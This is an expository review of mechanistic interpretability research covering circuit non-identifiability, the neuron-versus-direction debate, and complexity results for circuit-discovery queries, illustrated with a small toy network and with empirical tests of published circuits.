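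A network's components can also affect which algorithm it learns. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn to add without using these trigonometric identities. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found an alternative to the "clock" algorithm, named "pizza", and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. Even for a function this simple, researchers have to look inside a network to learn which algorithm it uses.

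### When the function has no name

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar proposal, developed independently and released soon after Vilas and colleagues' paper. It uses Marr's three levels without the level of primitives, and concentrates on neuroscience methods that suit each level. Vilas and colleagues say more about how to form and test a theory.

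He and colleagues also lean toward starting at the top. They advise interpretability researchers to study a behavior carefully before looking for its circuit, and cite neuroscientist Horace Barlow's remark that a wing would baffle someone who did not know that birds fly. Vilas and colleagues think both directions have delivered less than was promised, and recommend working from both ends at once.

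Deception is one of He and colleagues' examples. At the computational level, researchers would have to define what counts as lying for an AI system and find which inputs lead to it. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and at the implementation level, which parts of the model do this. He and colleagues observe that most work has started with the parts. Without a settled definition of deception, it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that a circuit is responsible for it.

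But starting at the top requires a description of what the network computes, and there may be no simple one. In the example of addition, researchers chose the function themselves, and mathematicians had long known the trigonometry. He and colleagues point out that engineers usually train a network because they have no algorithm for the task, so researchers don't know what to look for.

The function that a network computes may also differ from the one its behavior suggests. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks that label photographs of animals correctly, and so seem to recognize their shapes, relied more on texture than on shape when tested with altered images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. McCoy and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should think of a language model decoding a simple cipher as looking for probable words, which its training rewards, rather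 than following an abstract decoding procedure.

In these cases, careful experiments led to a better description that still fits in a sentence. That may not always be possible. As van Rooij argued about heuristics, any procedure exactly computes some function if its mistakes are counted as part of that function. An artificial network's weights specify this function completely, but with billions of numbers. "Factual recall" is shorter and easier to understand, but it is false wherever the model gets a fact wrong. A researcher can restrict the description to inputs where it holds, or treat the errors as a separate thing to explain. Vilas and colleagues suggest the second approach when they distinguish facts the model never learned from facts that a badly worded prompt fails to bring out. Neither approach guarantees that the remaining errors will follow any rule.

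### Several explanations for one network

Even when the function is simple and known, more than one explanation may fit the network perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to check every circuit.

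They first searched for circuits that still gave the right answers after they removed the rest of the network, and found 85. Then they tried to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true but not both. The other checks whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first. A match counted as perfect only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in a total of 159 places.

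The same neuron can be interpreted as computing different functions. Suppose its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". Its activations don't determine which threshold we should use.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match.

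A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had too many circuits to check them all, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement because circuits did not have to be minimal. A working circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection counted as two. But extra connections do not explain why two different algorithms both fit.

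The problem may be less severe in large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a small network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, then leveled off. A language model has to fit many tasks into its weights, which may leave less room for alternative explanations. But the researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size has to show why it would.

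Whether it matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can use any explanation that predicts them. But someone who wants to disable a behavior by removing its circuit may find that another circuit still produces it.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that testing explanations at several levels, as Vilas and colleagues recommend, could narrow down the candidates. The computational level does not help here, because every candidate computes XOR. Evidence about primitives might help if some gates appeared in many networks and others did not. But when two readings differ only in where someone divides a neuron's range of activation values, there may be nothing more to discover, and it may be sensible to stop asking which is right.

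### The return to single neurons

In 2024, the choice of unit was still unsettled, as the shift from neurons to directions showed. Researchers had found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, most famously one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret them, usually by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations into more meaningful pieces.

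In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. The essay attributes the confusing neurons in an early vision model to flaws in its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but at least 99 percent were after Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same.

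For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs turn out to be connected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one considers.

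Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide tests that depend less on such judgments. They wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and gave them to a second model, which predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage or on random text. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the parts of the Qwen model they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They also found some neurons with unrelated functions.

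Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" both times, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

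This is the kind of evidence Vilas and colleagues wanted to support a choice of unit. It also weakens their worry about scale, since Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters. But neurons are not the best unit for every purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

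An explanation built from clear neurons can also be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could follow an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if each part had a clear label. A researcher would still have to group the neurons into larger steps, which means choosing a level of abstraction again.

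The connections between units are also hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still consider neurons too mixed to be good units, but their main concern would apply even to perfect units. Parts of a network communicate through a shared channel with limited capacity, so the weights can strongly link two parts that never act together on real text. Someone who read the weights like the lines of a program would mistake these links for steps in the computation.

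## Circuit discovery as a set of computational problems

Whichever units researchers choose, they must also decide what they want a circuit for. "Find the circuit behind this behavior" is too vague to be a computational problem, because very different sets of neurons could count as an answer. Someone might want the neurons that can produce the behavior on their own, the neurons to remove to stop it, or the neurons to adjust to start it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by Adolfi and colleagues, defines these as separate problems, called circuit queries, and works out how hard each one is for multi-layer perceptrons. The paper, a spotlight at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, covers seven kinds of query in many variants, whereas the group's 2024 proof covered only the search for the smallest circuit that reproduces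 a behavior.

A very small network is enough to tell the queries apart. It has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which is 0 or 1. Three hidden neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, copy the inputs, and the output neuron fires if

2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ ≥ 2.

So the network outputs 1 if x₁ is 1, or if x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Removing a neuron means setting its activation to zero. The input and output neurons always stay, so a circuit in this network is determined by which hidden neurons are kept, and there are eight possible circuits.

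### What a query has to specify

Adolfi and colleagues define their problems using a template with blanks for the property the circuit should have, the inputs it should cover, and its allowed size.

The most familiar property is sufficiency. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the researcher removes everything else. On the input 111, the toy network's total is 4, so it fires. It still fires with only h₁ left, which gives a total of 2, or with only h₂ and h₃, which together also give 2. Any set that contains h₁, or both h₂ and h₃, is therefore sufficient on this input.

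A query with no limit on size has a useless answer, because the whole network is always sufficient. A researcher can instead ask for a circuit of at most u neurons, or for the smallest sufficient circuit, called the minimum. A third option is to ask for a minimal circuit, which contains no smaller circuit that would do the same job. A minimal circuit is not always a minimum one. On 111, both {h₁} and {h₂, h₃} are minimal, but only {h₁} has the minimum size.

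A query's coverage can be local, about given inputs such as 111, or global, about every possible input. In the toy network, no circuit smaller than the full set is globally sufficient, because the network gets 100 wrong without h₁ and 011 wrong without h₂ or h₃. The circuit {h₁} agrees with the network on seven of the eight inputs, so a researcher who did not test the eighth, 011, would conclude that h₂ and h₃ do nothing.

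These choices determine the circuit's affordances, meaning what someone can use it to describe, explain, predict or control. The smallest sufficient circuit gives the shortest description of how the network could produce the behavior. If a sufficient circuit is minimal, removing any one of its neurons will break the circuit, but it may not stop the whole network from producing the behavior. If h₁ is removed from the toy network, for example, h₂ and h₃ still make it fire on 111.

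### Breaking, steering and testing a network

To stop a behavior, a researcher needs an ablation set, a set of neurons whose removal from the whole network changes its output. On input 111, the smallest ablation sets have two neurons. Removing h₁ and either h₂ or h₃ leaves a total of only 1. Clamping generalizes ablation by fixing the chosen neurons at any given value, not just zero. On input 000, the toy network does not fire, but clamping h₁ to 1 makes it fire.

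A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that includes at least one member of every sufficient circuit, so removing it damages all of them. On 111 it must include h₁, because {h₁} is sufficient, and at least one of h₂ and h₃, because {h₂, h₃} is sufficient. Adolfi and colleagues also describe necessary circuits as the neurons that all circuits for a behavior share, but this doesn't match their formal definition. The circuits {h₁} and {h₂, h₃} share no hidden neuron, but {h₁, h₂} is a necessary circuit. The definition also has to exclude the output neuron, which belongs to every sufficient circuit and would otherwise be a trivial necessary circuit.

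In the toy network, the ablation sets and the necessary circuits on 111 are the same because all the weights are positive. They can differ when some neurons suppress the output. Suppose an output neuron fires if a + b − c is at least 1, and a, b and c are all active. Removing a silences the output, so {a} is an ablation set. It is not a necessary circuit, because b is sufficient on its own, and removing c as well would restore the behavior. Removing a necessary circuit gives a stronger guarantee, since no further removals can restore the behavior.

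The robustness query tests whether a behavior survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set H. On input 111, the toy network's behavior survives the loss of any one hidden neuron but not of every pair. It does survive the loss of both h₂ and h₃, so it is robust for k = 2 if H contains only those two. The query can show how much redundancy supports a behavior, or whether neurons that a circuit search left out could still matter.

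Setting a neuron to zero is somewhat arbitrary, because the neuron may never be at zero when the network runs normally. Removing it then puts the network in a state from which we learn little about how it usually works. Many researchers therefore use patching, in which they run the network on one input but give some neurons the activations they had on another. In the patching query, we look for a small set of neurons that, when patched, makes the network respond to the first input as it would to the second. For example, the toy network is silent on 010 and fires on 101. If we run it on 010 but give h₃ the activation it had on 101, the total rises from 1 to 2 and the network fires. h₃ can do this only because h₂ is already active, and patching is designed to find such effects of context.

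Gnostic neurons respond to a particular concept. Neuroscientists also call them grandmother neurons, after a hypothetical neuron that fires only when a person sees their grandmother. The researcher supplies a threshold, some inputs that contain the concept, and some that don't, and asks for at least k neurons that reach the threshold on all the inputs with the concept and on none of the others. If the inputs with the concept are 110 and 101, and those without it are 011 and 001, then h₁ qualifies in the toy network and the other two neurons don't.

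### How hard the queries are

Most of these queries are intractable. The table gives the main results of Adolfi and colleagues.

| Query | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation, clamping or patching set of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Necessary circuit of at most u neurons | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
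| Robustness to k removals | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| Number of sufficient circuits of at most u neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit or patching set | polynomial time | open |
| Gnostic neurons | polynomial time | open |

The classes coNP and Π₂ᵖ are NP and Σ₂ᵖ with the yes and no answers swapped. They suit robustness because the short evidence is for a "no" answer, namely a few neurons whose removal breaks the behavior. When H is the whole network, robustness to k removals means that no ablation set of k or fewer neurons exists, so robustness is hard because ablation is hard.

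The local and global columns differ because a global circuit is harder to check. One can check a proposed local circuit by running it on the given input and comparing the result with the network's. Checking a global circuit this way requires running it on every possible input. The toy network has only eight, but a network that takes 100 yes-or-no values has about 10³⁰. The global query therefore has the form typical of Σ₂ᵖ, "is there a circuit that works on every input?" The query for a necessary circuit has this form even on a single input, because one has to compare the proposed set with every sufficient circuit.

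For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global query is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ. They start from a logical formula that is always true and consists of many alternatives joined by "or", each a condition such as "a and b and not c". Deciding whether some k of these alternatives cover every case is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Their reduction gives each alternative its own neurons and makes all the other neurons indispensable, so the smallest globally sufficient circuit corresponds to the smallest set of alternatives that covers every case. They conjecture that a similar gap separates the local and global versions of their other queries.

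### A reduction for ablation

The proof that ablation is hard to approximate uses Dominating Set, the problem of choosing as few people as possible so that everyone else has a friend among them. The reduction turns a group of people into a network with four layers:

1. One neuron per person, which is active whatever the input.
2. One "and" neuron per person, which is active only if the neurons of that person and all their friends are active.
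3. One "not" neuron per person, which is active only if the person's "and" neuron is not.
4. An output neuron, which fires only if every "not" neuron is active.

In the intact network, all the "and" neurons are active, so all the "not" neurons are silent and the output is 0. To change the output to 1, the researcher has to silence every "and" neuron. A person's "and" neuron falls silent if the researcher removes the first-layer neuron of that person or of one of their friends. So removing a set of first-layer neurons changes the output to 1 exactly when the corresponding people form a dominating set.

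Removing neurons outside the first layer can't make the ablation set smaller. Removing an "and" neuron covers only one person, and removing that person's first-layer neuron covers at least that person. Removing a "not" neuron is counterproductive, because the output neuron needs all of them. The smallest ablation set is therefore the same size as the smallest dominating set, so a fast procedure for finding the smallest ablation set would also solve Dominating Set quickly.

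Because the two sizes are equal, the smallest ablation set is also hard to approximate. A fast procedure that always found an ablation set at most ten times larger than necessary would find dominating sets with the same guarantee. Theorists have proved that no fast procedure can do this, for ten or any other constant, if FPT ≠ W[1]. That assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which is enough for the corresponding proof about necessary circuits.

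These results are stronger than those for sufficient circuits, where nobody has ruled out a fast procedure that always comes within a factor of two. Dominating-set reductions give the same result for clamping and patching. So finding "a reasonably small set of neurons that stops the behavior" may still be intractable if "reasonably small" means within a fixed factor of the smallest possible.

Adolfi and colleagues consider five kinds of approximation in all. Two concern the size of the answer, which may exceed the optimum by a fixed number of neurons or by a percentage that one can make as small as one likes. The other three allow for chance or occasional failure:

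- a procedure that is always fast and is wrong on only a small number of inputs
- a procedure that is always fast and gives the right answer to each input with high probability
- a procedure that is always right and is fast with high probability

They rule these out for all of their hard queries, but they only sketch the argument, which needs further assumptions about complexity classes. Allowing failure on only a small number of inputs is also a very strict standard. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with description length, so even a billionth of them can be an enormous number. The result therefore does not exclude a fast procedure that succeeds on 99.9 percent of networks.

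### Fixing the parameters

So far, the analysis follows the first steps of the procedure that cognitive scientists use on theories of the mind. Adolfi and colleagues state the problem, prove that it is hard, and then look for parameters that might explain why. Wareham, one of the three researchers, had already done the same for analogy.

The analysis uses fourteen parameters. Seven describe the network: its number of layers, the width of its widest layer, its total number of neurons, its numbers of input and output neurons, its largest weight and its largest bias. The other seven describe the requested circuit in the same terms. Finding a sufficient circuit of limited size is W[1]-hard even when twelve of the fourteen are small at once. Hardness for a set of parameters also holds for its subsets, so this result covers all 4,095 nonempty subsets of those twelve.

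The list omits two parameters, the network's width and its total number of neurons. A small total makes the problem tractable, but only because one can then try every circuit. Limiting both the width and the number of layers has the same effect because it limits the total. The theorems do not establish whether the problem is tractable for a network that is narrow but very deep.

Ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits also stay hard when the number of layers, the largest weight and the size of the requested set are small. Clamping is hard in networks with a single hidden layer, like the toy network. It is also hard in such networks to find the fewest input values that fix the output, whatever the other inputs are. On input 111, the value of x₁ alone fixes the toy network's output. Adolfi and colleagues include this query about inputs to show that their techniques work outside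 circuit discovery. Earlier researchers had already proved it hard for deeper networks.

For theories of the mind, the next step is to find out which parameters stay small when people do the task. For circuit discovery, it would be to measure which parameters stay small in trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues leave most of this work to experimenters, and suggest that theorists could use the regularities experimenters find to choose which parameters to try.

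### Counting circuits

Before searching for a circuit, a researcher may want to know how many there are. If there are many sufficient circuits, an unsystematic search has a good chance of finding one. If they also differ greatly from one another, the circuit it finds is only one of several competing explanations. In the toy network on input 111, five of the eight sets of hidden neurons are sufficient, and two of those five are minimal.

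Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting sufficient circuits of limited size is intractable, even when parameters such as the number of layers are small. Counting minimal circuits of any size is also intractable, even for one input. Nobody has settled whether finding one such circuit is hard. Méloux and colleagues obtained their counts for XOR networks by checking every circuit, and the theorems suggest that no method will do much better in general.

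### Borrowing solvers from logic

For an interpretability researcher, an NP-complete problem is better than a harder one because any problem in NP can be efficiently translated into Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Programmers have spent decades developing solvers for Satisfiability. No solver is fast on every formula, but many are fast on formulas that come up in practice, and theorists understand these solvers much better than they understand the heuristics used in interpretability.

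For the toy network the translation is short enough to write down. Let r₁ mean that the circuit keeps h₁, and likewise for r₂ and r₃. On 111 a circuit is sufficient exactly when

(r₁ or r₂) and (r₁ or r₃).

To limit the circuit to at most one hidden neuron, we add the constraint that no two of r₁, r₂ and r₃ are both true. Only setting r₁ to true and the others to false satisfies the whole formula, so the solver returns {h₁}. A larger network needs a much longer formula, because the formula must also describe the arithmetic inside each neuron, but its length grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

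A solver of this kind can also show that a formula has no solution, which means that no circuit of the requested size exists. A heuristic search can't establish this by failing to find one. Adolfi and colleagues propose the translation for local sufficient circuits, ablation, clamping and patching, but they don't test how solvers perform on the resulting formulas.

The global query for sufficient circuits has no efficient translation into a single formula of this kind unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are the same class, which few theorists believe. The local and global queries are both intractable in the worst case, but in practice researchers can give only the local one to an ordinary solver.

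### Queries that are tractable

Gnostic neurons are easy to find because each neuron can be checked separately. The researcher runs the network once on every supplied input, records the activations and keeps the neurons that meet the definition. With 1,000 inputs and a million neurons, that is a billion comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds. The other queries are harder because they involve combinations of neurons, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the network.

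However, a gnostic neuron may have no influence on the output. A neuron can respond reliably to dogs even if the network never uses its response. Adolfi and colleagues point out that adding the requirement that silencing the neuron changes some behavior keeps the query tractable, since this too can be tested one neuron at a time.

Checking robustness on a given input is tractable when the tested set H is small. A procedure can remove each possible group of neurons in H in turn and check whether the output changes. This takes about a million runs of the network for 20 neurons and about a trillion for 40, regardless of the size of the rest of the network. The query is therefore fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the size of H.

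This parameter has an advantage over the ones cognitive scientists use, because an interpretability researcher chooses H and can keep it small. The result then applies only to the chosen neurons. By contrast, a psychologist who claims that people draw analogies quickly because few objects are involved has to show that people do deal with few objects at a time.

Unless P = NP, a small H does not by itself make the global version tractable as well. Adolfi and colleagues write in their discussion that it does, but their table of results lists that case as open, and their proof also requires the network to have few input neurons. Suppose a network computes whether a logical formula is true of its inputs, and its output neuron fires only if the formula is true and one extra, always-active neuron is in place. Removing the extra neuron silences the output, which changes the result on some input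 exactly when the formula can be true. A fast way to test that single neuron against every input would therefore solve Satisfiability.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

When no parameter makes a theory of the mind tractable, the theorist has to change the function that the theory says the mind computes. Adolfi and colleagues similarly change the problem of finding sufficient circuits, by adapting Ramaswamy's quasi-minimal circuits from brains to artificial networks. They call a neuron a breaking point if removing it breaks the circuit. Every neuron in a minimal circuit is a breaking point, whereas in a quasi-minimal circuit the researcher knows of only one.

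The algorithm is the same kind of binary search that Ramaswamy proposed for brains. It assumes that the complete network works and the empty one fails, and it searches the series of removals for two consecutive networks where the first works and the second does not.

Suppose the order for the toy network is h₂, h₁, h₃, and the input is 111. The series is then

{h₁, h₂, h₃} → {h₁, h₃} → {h₃} → { }.

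The algorithm first tests {h₁, h₃}, which works because its total is 3. It then tests {h₃}, which fails because its total is 1. These two sets are neighbors, so the algorithm returns {h₁, h₃} with h₁ as the breaking point. It makes two tests here and would make about ten for a network of 1,000 neurons.

The answer contains a superfluous neuron, h₃, but one can't tell this from the algorithm's output. Four of the six possible removal orders lead to a minimal circuit. The algorithm returns {h₁} if it removes h₂ and h₃ first, and {h₂, h₃} if it removes h₁ first. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using a heuristic, such as a gradient-based estimate of how much each neuron matters, to remove the least important neurons first. The circuit will be sufficient and have a known breaking point whatever the order, so a bad estimate can only make it larger.

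Removing the breaking point breaks the circuit, but the whole network may still work without it. For example, the toy network still fires on input 111 when only h₁ is removed. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit therefore gives us a working part of the network and one neuron that this part depends on, but it does not show how to switch the behavior off.

The guarantee that the empty network fails can hold for a trivial reason. On input 000, the toy network outputs 0 no matter how many hidden neurons one removes. The only breaking point is the output neuron, because without it the network has no output. In a network with a yes-or-no output, the method is therefore much more informative about what makes the network fire than about what keeps it silent.

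The same search works for patching. It begins with no patched neurons, adds patches in some order, and repeatedly halves the series until it finds a single patch that changes the output to the desired one. The search would run the same way for global queries, but each test would have to cover every input. Whether some other method makes global quasi-minimal circuits tractable is an open problem.

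### Between quasi-minimal and minimum

A researcher who can run more tests can get a better circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality, from quasi-minimal (the weakest) to minimum (the strongest). In the second grade, every neuron is a breaking point. Such a circuit can still contain unnecessary neurons. If two neurons cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. The third grade is minimality in the sense used by Adolfi and colleagues, where no group of neurons of any size can be removed without breaking the circuit.

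To reach the second grade, a procedure can go through the neurons one at a time, remove each one the circuit works without, and repeat the pass until it removes nothing. Repetition is needed because a neuron that mattered at first may become unnecessary after later removals. For n components, this takes on the order of n² tests, compared with n for a single pass and log n for the halving search. With 1,000 components, that is roughly 1,000,000 tests for the repeated passes, 1,000 for a single pass, and 10 for the halving search.

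A single pass is enough to reach the third grade if adding neurons to a working circuit can never break it, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. The toy network has this property on 111 because every active neuron increases the total. A pass in the order h₂, h₁, h₃ removes h₂, must keep h₁, and then removes h₃, which the halving search had left in, so the result is {h₁}. A pass that starts with h₁ ends with {h₂, h₃}, which is minimal but not the smallest.

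In the earlier hardness proofs, the network that Adolfi and colleagues built to encode friendships has only positive weights between its neurons, so it is monotonic too. A single pass would quickly find a minimal circuit in it. The problem is hard there because the solution must be the smallest circuit, which a researcher who only wants a circuit with nothing superfluous in it does not need.

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues use the fact that, in a monotonic network, a circuit works exactly when it contains at least one neuron from every set whose removal would break the network. On input 111, the smallest of these sets in the toy network are {h₁, h₂} and {h₁, h₃}. The smallest set that includes a neuron from both is {h₁}, which is the smallest sufficient circuit. The same two sets appeared in the logical formula for this network as "r₁ or r₂" and "r₁ or r₃".

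The Hitting Set problem is to choose the fewest elements that include at least one member of every set on a list. It is NP-hard, but existing solvers often handle it well. The procedure of Hadad and colleagues collects small breaking sets (at most three components each in their experiments) and gives them to such a solver. The solver's answer can never be larger than the smallest circuit. If the answer works as a circuit, it is the smallest one. If it doesn't, its size is still a lower limit, which can show that a circuit found by a faster method is at or near the minimum size. In some of their runs, a single pass had already found a minimum-size circuit.

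Hadad and colleagues also used a kind of coverage between local and global. They required a circuit's output to stay close to the network's on every input in a small region around each given image, a region that includes infinitely many slightly altered versions of the image. They checked this with a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output for a whole region at once.

On a network that classifies handwritten digits, circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs averaged about 13 neurons, and only 19 percent of them matched the network across the whole region. When the verifier checked every removal, the circuits were only slightly larger, averaging about 16 neurons, and all of them matched the network across the region. Across four image datasets, between 9.5 and 46.5 percent of the circuits tested only on samples did so.

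Finding a circuit for the digits took about a third of a second with samples but ten minutes with the verifier, and the verifier took about 50 minutes on small color photographs. Getting closer to a minimal circuit also took longer. The halving search was the fastest but found the largest circuits, the single pass found smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was the slowest but came closest to the minimum. All of these were small vision networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

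## What the hardness results do and do not say about interpretability in practice

Researchers published circuits for several years before anyone proved that finding them is intractable in general. Adolfi and colleagues think their theorems help explain why circuit searches often succeed and why so many of the circuits they find have flaws. They also think that experiments so far count against the hope that trained networks are easy cases, but none of these claims follows from the theorems alone.

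### Why automated searches find anything

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published an algorithm that finds circuits automatically by going through a network's parts one at a time and removing each part that makes little difference to the behavior. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it probably doesn't solve the problems they proved hard, such as finding a minimal sufficient circuit. They think it produces interesting results because it is well suited to the easier problem of finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behavior and has at least one part whose removal is known to break it. Such a circuit can contain many superfluous neurons and may fail on new inputs, both common faults in the circuits researchers find.

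The example doesn't fit the paper's own theorems. They show that it is hard to find a minimal circuit with at most u neurons, but Conmy's algorithm has no size limit to meet. The paper's table of results lists the problem without the limit as open, and no one has ruled out a fast procedure that always finds a minimal circuit of some size. The limit makes the problem hard because any sufficient circuit with at most u neurons contains a minimal circuit that is no larger, so a small minimal circuit exists exactly when a small sufficient one does.

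Hadad and colleagues proved that removing parts one at a time, even in repeated passes, fails to find a minimal circuit in infinitely many cases. Another method might not have this weakness.

Niels and Iván show in a LessWrong post that the failure can even depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. A search that tests parts one at a time keeps two parts that cancel each other out, but removes them if the researcher counts the pair as one part.

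Quasi-minimality is also too weak to explain why the algorithm's results are interesting. A whole network usually qualifies, because it reproduces its own behavior and breaks without its output neuron. An algorithm could therefore meet this standard and return something useless. If the algorithm returns small circuits that work, some property of the networks must be part of the reason. The networks may be close to monotonic, and monotonicity lets a single pass find a minimal circuit.

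Hadad and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a circuit must give nearly the right output whatever the removed parts are doing, within a range that includes their normal activity and any mixture of the activations it allows. Putting a part back then can't break the circuit, because the circuit already had to work with that part's normal activity. This makes it easier to find a minimal circuit, although each check takes much longer.

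### Circuits that fail on new inputs

Researchers sometimes find a circuit that reproduces a network's behavior on their test data, then discover that it doesn't on other inputs. Friedman and colleagues call such cases "interpretability illusions". Adolfi and colleagues think these illusions arise partly because finding a small circuit that works on every input (a global query) belongs to a harder complexity class than finding one that works on a given input (a local query).

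A local circuit could fail on other inputs even if both queries were easy, because the local query doesn't cover those inputs. The difference in complexity helps explain why researchers settle for the local query, but it doesn't predict how often their circuits will fail.

The experiments by Hadad and colleagues fit this more limited explanation. Circuits that a verifier checked across a whole region of images were only a little larger than those tested on samples, but they took thousands of times as long to find. The main obstacle was therefore the time needed to check circuits rather than a shortage of good ones. The experiments don't show whether equally small circuits could work on every possible image.

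The same problem arises with the values researchers give the parts they remove. Hadad and colleagues found circuits by setting these parts to zero or to their average activation, then let the activations vary over a continuous range. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits stayed faithful, depending on the dataset and the method. Circuits verified over the whole range were about the same size, and slightly smaller on handwritten digits.

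In language models, the inputs that matter most for safety may be missing from the test data. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92 percent of activations barely affects a model's predictions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises this work but points out that researchers wanted interpretability partly because models can do new and harmful things in unexpected situations. An average over ordinary text could stay almost the same even if the discarded activations mattered a great deal in one of those situations.

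### Tests of six published circuits

Adolfi and colleagues write that trained networks could in principle have a structure that makes general circuit queries easy, but that the available evidence is against this. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite experiments as a sign that real problems are at least as hard as worst-case analysis suggests. These include tests by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

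Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs, so the correct answer was known. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained transformers. Two of these four came from GPT-2 small, an early language model. One completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the other completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The remaining two came from toy models. One continues repeated patterns, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and the other predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

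The tests compared each circuit with an ideal one:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example of the task, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the whole model as the other way round.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an example should be unrelated to how well the whole model did.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers had added for comparison.

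The compiled circuits behaved as expected, but none of the four discovered circuits passed the equivalence test. The repeated-pattern circuit passed the other two tests, and the Python circuit passed only minimality. Both circuits from GPT-2 failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the "Mary" circuit, with little effect on how closely either circuit matched the model.

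The circuits were still much better than chance. The GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, and the other two outperformed random circuits containing 30 percent.

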